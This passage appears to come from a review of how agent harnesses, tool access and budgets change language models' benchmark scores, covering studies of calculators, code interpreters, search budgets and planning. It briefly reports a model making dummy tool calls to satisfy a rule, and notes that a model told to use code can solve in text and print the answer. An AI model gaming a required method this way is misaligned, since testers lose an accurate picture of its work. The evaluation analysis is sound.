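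Adding features to a harness can also make results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests about the same software project and started each request afresh. No richer harness beat mini-SWE-agent, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. The model's regression rate rose from 26% in mini-SWE-agent to between 36% and 62% in the richer harnesses. For most other pairs of model and harness, the difference could have been due to chance.

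### Larger effects in 2025

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit from specialised harnesses. The study tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. A harness made for the task beat a general one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small set of software repairs, and in 9 of 12 on a benchmark where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

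Their most striking example of cost is less useful for isolating the harness's effect, because the two agents also used different models. On a web-browsing benchmark, an agent running GPT-5 cost $171 and one running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, with only two points between their scores. The better harness also depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct.

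Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model read many of the logs, and found that one harness's prompt for a customer-service benchmark included worked examples from the test itself. The harness would have looked good from its scores alone. They had already finished those runs and had to throw out the results.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores from different sources that suggest the harness's effect has shrunk as models improved. On SWE-bench Verified, the source of Liu and Han's repair tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its developer's own harness. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 64.9% and 72.7%. In Liu and Han's runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses scored between 93.1% and 95.1%. The trend is only suggestive, because different teams produced these numbers under different conditions and a model that solves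 nearly everything leaves little room for a harness to help.

### Why the games differ from the repairs

A coding agent that loses its earlier reasoning can usually recover by reading the code and its own edits and rerunning a test. This may be why keeping the reasoning made no clear difference to GLM-5.3-Flash. On the hardest repairs, the model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code, which keeps the model's reasoning in the history, compared with 38 in mini-SWE-agent and 36 in OpenCode. But the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game aren't written down anywhere. If the harness deletes what the model worked out and the model didn't put it in its notes, the model has to infer the rules again from the moves it can still see.

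Forgetting also affects scores differently in coding tests and games. A coding agent that reads the same file twice can still pass, and the repeated read only adds to the bill. A player who needs twice as many actions loses three quarters of the points for that level and may never reach the later levels that count most.

If memory is the explanation, coding scores should change a lot when memory is short. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes an experiment by Lewis in which they did. The model had very little room for its history, and better context management alone raised its completed repairs from 43 to 72 out of 169. In the Shandong study, running out of memory rarely mattered. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent overflowed the model's context, but mostly on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed.

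The baselines also differed. The coding studies mostly compared finished products that developers had already tuned, while ARC Prize compared one such setup with a deliberately minimal interface. Coding scores can differ just as much when one harness barely works. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

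*Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes a general hypothesis that would fit both cases. An agent can't work at all below some minimum harness, which would depend on the model and the task. Above that minimum, a few basic parts raise its success quickly, and further engineering then mainly improves things like safety and convenience. GPT-5.6 Sol in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was probably still in the range of quick gains, where restoring its memory could nearly triple its score.

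## Can access to tools make a model look weaker than it is?

A model can do worse with a tool than without one, although it could always ignore the tool. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that the small model Qwen3-4B solved 85.44% of a set of school word problems in text but only 52.08% with a calculator. They call this kind of loss the "tool-use tax".

The format for calling tools may hinder the model. The model may also reason less once it has a tool, or choose badly between using the tool and doing the work itself. In each case, the score with tools understates what the model can do, but the remedies differ.

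### A working calculator and a useless one

Zhang and colleagues took 500 problems from GSM8K and made four extra versions of each by adding distracting sentences, for a total of 2,500. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. A distractor might say that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer, which doesn't change the answer of 72.

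Each model was tested under four conditions. In the first, it reasoned in text. In the second, it used the prompt style of a tool-calling agent but had no tool. In the third, it could call a calculator, but the harness replaced the result with a useless placeholder. In the fourth, the calculator worked.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 85.44 | 91.40 | 90.72 |
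| Tool-calling style, no tool | 84.84 | 78.56 | 86.76 |
| Calculator with useless output | 30.64 | 50.92 | 48.84 |
| Working calculator | 52.08 | 75.76 | 76.60 |

The differences between successive rows add up to the total loss. For Qwen3-4B, this gives

**−33.36 = −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44**

Zhang and colleagues call these parts the cost of the style, the cost of the calling protocol and the gain from computation. On this reading, the protocol lowered Qwen3-4B's performance by more than twice as much as the calculator raised it.

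But the protocol can't account for the whole 54.20-point loss, because the third condition also takes away the results the model asked for. The agent's prompt tells it to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to "compute in your head". With a useless calculator, a model that obeys has no way to get the answer. Codex had a similar handicap when it had to state the output of code that nobody ran. So the 21.44 points largely measure the benefit of repairing the calculator.

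Adding the last two terms avoids this problem. Once Qwen3-4B was using the tool-calling style, access to a working calculator lowered its score by 32.76 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of making calls from the effect of the calculator's arithmetic.

The distractors don't explain the gap either. On the original problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.00% in text and 51.20% with the calculator, a wider gap than on the full set. The other two models also had wider gaps on the original problems.

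### Where did the reasoning go?

Another difference between the prompts probably matters more. The text prompt tells the model to think step by step before it writes anything else. The calculator prompt asks for a final answer followed by a "brief explanation", so the model can submit a number without first writing out a solution.

Qwen3-4B made only 1.4 calculator calls per problem on average. Zhang and colleagues attributed 58% of its failures to too few successful calculation steps. In Natalia's problem, a model that calculated 48 / 2 and stopped would answer 24. When the harness made the calculator return the correct final answer for any input, the score rose to 89.20%, so the model usually used the calculator's output.

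The paper's remedy also suggests that missing reasoning was a large part of the problem. When the model tries to submit an answer, a small trained classifier decides whether to send it back to check its work and call the calculator again. On held-out problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%. Prompts that also told the model to reason in words before the next call raised it to 74.88%, recovering three quarters of the loss. But the remedy recovered only 23% of the loss for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the larger models must have had other problems too.

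### Does the calculator help on different problems?

Zhang and colleagues report how many of Qwen3-4B's failures with the calculator were on problems it had also failed in text. From that figure and the two scores, we can work out the whole overlap:

| | Right with calculator | Wrong with calculator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in text** | 1,185 | 951 | 2,136 |
| **Wrong in text** | 117 | 247 | 364 |
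| **Total** | 1,302 | 1,198 | 2,500 |

The model gained 117 problems and lost 951. Most of its failures with the calculator were therefore on problems that it could solve.

They also calculate an overlap ratio. They take the problems that a model solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one, and ask how many of them it had also solved in text:

**overlap ratio = (helped by the tool and solved in text) / (helped by the tool)**

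For Qwen3-4B, this is 603/673, or 89.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the calculator mostly duplicated an ability the model already had.

That is probably true, but the ratio adds little evidence for it. The model solved 85.4% of all the problems in text, without the tool, so 673 problems picked at random would have given an overlap of about 85%.

The ratio is more useful when it falls well below the text score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several passages, GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.1% correctly in text, but its overlap ratio was 56.1%. The model used tools to search and read the supplied passages, and they helped disproportionately with questions it had failed in text. The ratio covers only 57 questions, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Using tools on HotpotQA lowered each of the three models' overall scores by less than 3 points.

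### The same model in another harness

Qwen3-4B lost much less with a different harness. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested it in *TIDE-Bench* on 500 GSM8K problems, and it scored 89.6% without tools and 86.8% with a set of tools that included a Python interpreter. The problems and the tool differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But a loss of 3 points in one harness and 40 in another suggests that most of the larger loss came from the prompts and the calculator interface, not from tool use in general.

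Zhang and colleagues tested only small or old models. *TIDE-Bench* includes larger and somewhat newer ones, and access to tools raised or lowered their scores depending on the task. The table shows their results on hard competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

| Model | Mathematics, no tools (%) | Mathematics, tools (%) | Facts, no tools (%) | Facts, tools (%) |
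|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 35.8 | 3.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 17.4 | 42.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |

GPT-5.4 solved 42 fewer of the 500 mathematics problems with tools than without them, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Tools can therefore lower a more capable model's score too. But they don't always hurt stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the hidden-formula task with code.

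A model with tools can score poorly just because the test harness uses a different tool-call format from the one the model expects. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained specifically to use search tools. It answered only 4.8% of a sample of SimpleQA questions correctly, while most of the other models scored above 50%. All of its runs contained formatting errors. The harness named the search tool "google_search_tool" instead of "search" and expected a single query instead of a list, and either change was enough to break the model's calls.

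That score is almost useless as evidence of how well the model can research a question. Su and colleagues also saw Qwen2.5 models write Python in a format that the harness couldn't parse, or forget to print the result. Testers can find failures like these by counting calls that produced an error or no output, and should do so before judging the model's ability.

### Better answers, weaker solutions

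Tools can raise the share of correct answers and still make the written solutions worse. A student who tries a thousand values on a computer may find the smallest value of an expression without showing why nothing smaller is possible. That is a bad solution if the examiner asked for a proof, though it is fine if the examiner asked only for a number.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this "tool-induced myopia". They collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model classified Python as useful but not enough for a full solution. They used 1,000 of these to test seven models with and without a code interpreter. The models chose when to run code.

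Besides checking final answers, the researchers measured the quality of the solutions in three ways, using only solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5 compared the two solutions to a problem and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy or arithmetic. A judge counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and a separate model scored each step.

| Model | Correct, text (%) | Correct, interpreter available (%) | Judge preferred text (%) | Judge preferred interpreter (%) |
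|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Average of all seven | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |

The interpreter raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, but the judge slightly preferred the solutions written without it. The share of missing steps rose from 46.2% to 48.8%. With the interpreter, the models made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors in logic and assumptions.

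The results for individual models don't support a general trade-off between accurate answers and good reasoning. The interpreter raised accuracy most for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which were also the only two models whose solutions the judge didn't rate worse when they had the interpreter. The judge clearly preferred the solutions Claude Opus 4 wrote with the interpreter.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that the advantage of text grew with the number of tool calls. More calls may have led to worse reasoning, but some problems also invite a long numerical search and are hard to explain afterwards. The researchers checked by hand the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found myopia in 54.3%. That is good evidence that the problem exists, but the rate among ordinary solutions is probably much lower.

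A weaker written solution also doesn't show that the model reasoned badly. Most of GPT-5's and o4-mini's reasoning is hidden, so the judge saw only what appeared in their responses. A model that finds the answer with code has little reason to derive it again unless the task requires a derivation. If a tester wants to know whether a model can prove a result, the prompt should require a proof in both conditions.

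Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they told the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge then preferred the model's new solutions to its original solutions with the interpreter in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

The other remedy was training the model on pairs of solutions with the same results, one with proper reasoning and one that relied too heavily on code. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and the missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or six problems, which could be chance. The model that scored individual steps rated the solutions lower after both remedies, so it's unclear how much the reasoning improved.

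### Running code to confirm an answer

Models also call tools after they have finished the work. In one transcript that Su and colleagues print, Qwen3-235B had to find the probability that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that the player had won some prize. The player picks four numbers out of ten, and two matches are enough for a prize. The model counted 90 draws with two matches, 24 with three and one with four, so the probability was 1/115. It then wrote a Python program to check the counts.

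Su and colleagues found that in 81% of runs on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, a version of Qwen3-235B wrote an answer before it called Python. Someone who counted tool calls would conclude that the model depended heavily on the interpreter, when in most runs it already had an answer.

The prompt may have caused some of this. The paper's system prompt for another set of tasks includes an instruction to verify all calculations with Python. If the mathematics prompt was similar, the model was following instructions.

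Checks like these can still make a model look expensive. Su and colleagues estimate the computing cost of a run as

**cost = Σ (r + γrw)**

where *r* is the number of tokens the model reads in a call, *w* is the number it writes, and γ depends on the model and the hardware. The first term is the cost of processing the history, and the second is the cost of consulting it for every new token. For Qwen3-235B, γ is 0.00163.

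Suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000, which uses 5,260 units. It then runs a check, reads a history of 3,100 tokens and writes another 100. The second call uses about 3,605 units, so the check adds 69% to the units used but only 10% to the tokens written. The actual runs with a confirming call used 1.77 times as many units as those without one. The formula assumes that the computer processes the whole history again after every tool call, and a check would use far fewer units if the history stayed in the cache.

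A check that usually confirms the answer may still catch an occasional mistake. To measure its value, a tester can save the answer the model wrote before the tool call and compare it with the one it submits. If the two almost always match, the score reflects the model's work in text, even if the logs contain a lot of code.

### Forcing a method, then letting the model choose

A model with access to tools has to judge when they are worth using, so its score depends on how well it works in text, how well it works with code, and how well it chooses between them. Psychologists have a method for separating these three abilities.

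Siegler and Lemaire (1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*. People can multiply in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. When they choose freely, they tend to use the calculator on harder problems, so comparing results by method understates how well the calculator works. The choice/no-choice method therefore adds conditions that each require everyone to use one particular method on every problem. These conditions show how well each method works, and the free-choice condition then shows how well people choose.

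The same design works for text and code. Take again the invented model that solved 60 of 100 tasks in text and 75 with an interpreter, and suppose that it had to use code to get the 75. It can solve 55 tasks either way, five only in text and 20 only with code, so its choice matters for 25 tasks. If it chooses the better method for *x* of them, its score with a free choice is

**F = 55 + x**

A model that always chose the better method would solve 80 tasks, and one that chose at random would solve 67.5 on average. Suppose this model solves 70. It chose the better method for 15 of the 25 tasks where the choice mattered, only slightly better than chance, and it would have solved 75 by always using code. A test that only let the model choose its method would therefore underestimate what it can do with code by five tasks.

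This calculation assumes that a method works equally well when the model chooses it and when the tester imposes it. It also ignores luck, so a real test would need several attempts with each method.

Most tests of tool use lack one of the conditions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared making a model answer in text with letting it choose between text and code, but they never required it to use code. This hardly matters for Claude Opus 4, which used code on 99.8% of the problems. GPT-5 used code on only 73.7%, so its gain of 4.4 points reflects both the value of code and the model's choices about when to use it.

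Zhang and colleagues tested text and calculator separately, so their results show how much Qwen3-4B could have gained by choosing well between them. Always choosing the method that worked would have solved 2,253 of the 2,500 problems, or 90.1%. That is 4.7 points better than text alone, although some of the gain would be luck. The calculator lowered the model's score by 33 points, but it could have raised the score slightly if the model had used it only when it helped.

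Testers also need to check that a model uses the method they impose. A model told to use code can solve the problem in text and then write a program that prints the answer. The recursive model that Dahal and colleagues tested made dummy calls to satisfy a similar rule.

### Can a model keep to a budget that it set?

To choose well, a model has to predict which tasks it can solve and how much effort they will take. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested these predictions without tools. They first ran each model on every problem to record whether it succeeded and how many tokens it wrote. They then gave it groups of up to 30 problems with a total token budget, usually half of what it had needed before. The model had to decide which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each.

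Each plan received two scores, one with advisory budgets and one with enforced budgets. With advisory budgets, the model could use as many tokens as it needed on each problem until the total ran out. With enforced budgets, the allowance it had set for each problem became a hard limit. An unfinished answer scored zero, and the full allowance counted as spent even if the model had used less.

The measure of planning is

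**η = (V − R) / (P − R)**

where *V* is the number of problems that the plan solves, *R* is the average for a random plan, and *P* is the best possible number. If a random plan solves 8 problems, the best plan 14 and the model's plan 11, then η is 0.5. If the model's plan solves only 5, η is −0.5.

With advisory budgets, a model that planned well in one subject often did no better than chance in another. Letting a model reason at length raised its accuracy but didn't consistently improve its planning. With enforced budgets, η was negative for most of the 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning had a positive score in all four subjects.

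The enforced scores are harsher than they look because the model's plan had a limit on each problem, while the random plans that set the zero point did not. The model also seems not to have known its limit while it was solving a problem. A negative η therefore shows that the allowances were too small for the way the model normally works, not that it couldn't have worked within them.

In a separate test, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told each of three models its allowance and asked it to be concise, but did not enforce the limit. All three models usually exceeded it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its allowance on 36.6% of the problems, GLM 5.1 on 16.0% and Kimi K2.5 on 6.0%.

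Yet all three became more accurate, by 1.9, 8.3 and 4.9 points respectively. GLM 5.1 went from 10% to 61% on AIME problems. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta think the request to be concise made the model commit to an answer sooner instead of drifting. Anyone who saw only the 10% score would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

Some models also planned to attempt unsolvable problems. When every problem in a group was unsolvable, the best plan was to attempt none. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three quarters of these problems, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B left out fewer than 8%. The standard prompt didn't warn the models that some problems might be unsolvable, so these figures measure whether they noticed without help.

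### Fourteen searches out of a hundred

Models can also use too little of their budget. Controllers sometimes stop with most of their calls unused, and a single agent with search tools can do the same. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a standard agent loop on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The agent could search the web and open pages, with separate caps on searches and page visits. They then added a "budget tracker", which showed the agent after each tool call how many calls it had used and how many remained.

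| Agent | Cap on each tool | Correct (%) | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| With budget tracker | 10 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed how many the standard agent made. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck. Its accuracy at a cap of 100 is therefore poor evidence of what the model could find with 100 searches.

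With the tracker, the agent did as well at a cap of 10 as the standard agent did at 100. At a cap of 100, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. It also raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in the other eight combinations of three models and three sets of questions. Each gain is small, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. The tracker also included advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of resources, so its numbers alone may not have caused the improvement.

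Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system that plans its searches, checks each proposed answer and can start again with the remaining budget. With the same caps of 100, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 24.6%. A version that stopped at its first verified answer scored 18.7%, so about half of the improvement over the standard agent came from continuing to search after that point. The rest came from the planning, the checks and the tracker, and part of that gain was due to the harness.

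These scores are far below Kimi K2.5's, but newer agents also leave budgets unused. When a larger cap doesn't raise a score, testers should check how many calls the agent made. They should then run it again, telling it how much of its budget remains, before they conclude that more searching wouldn't help.
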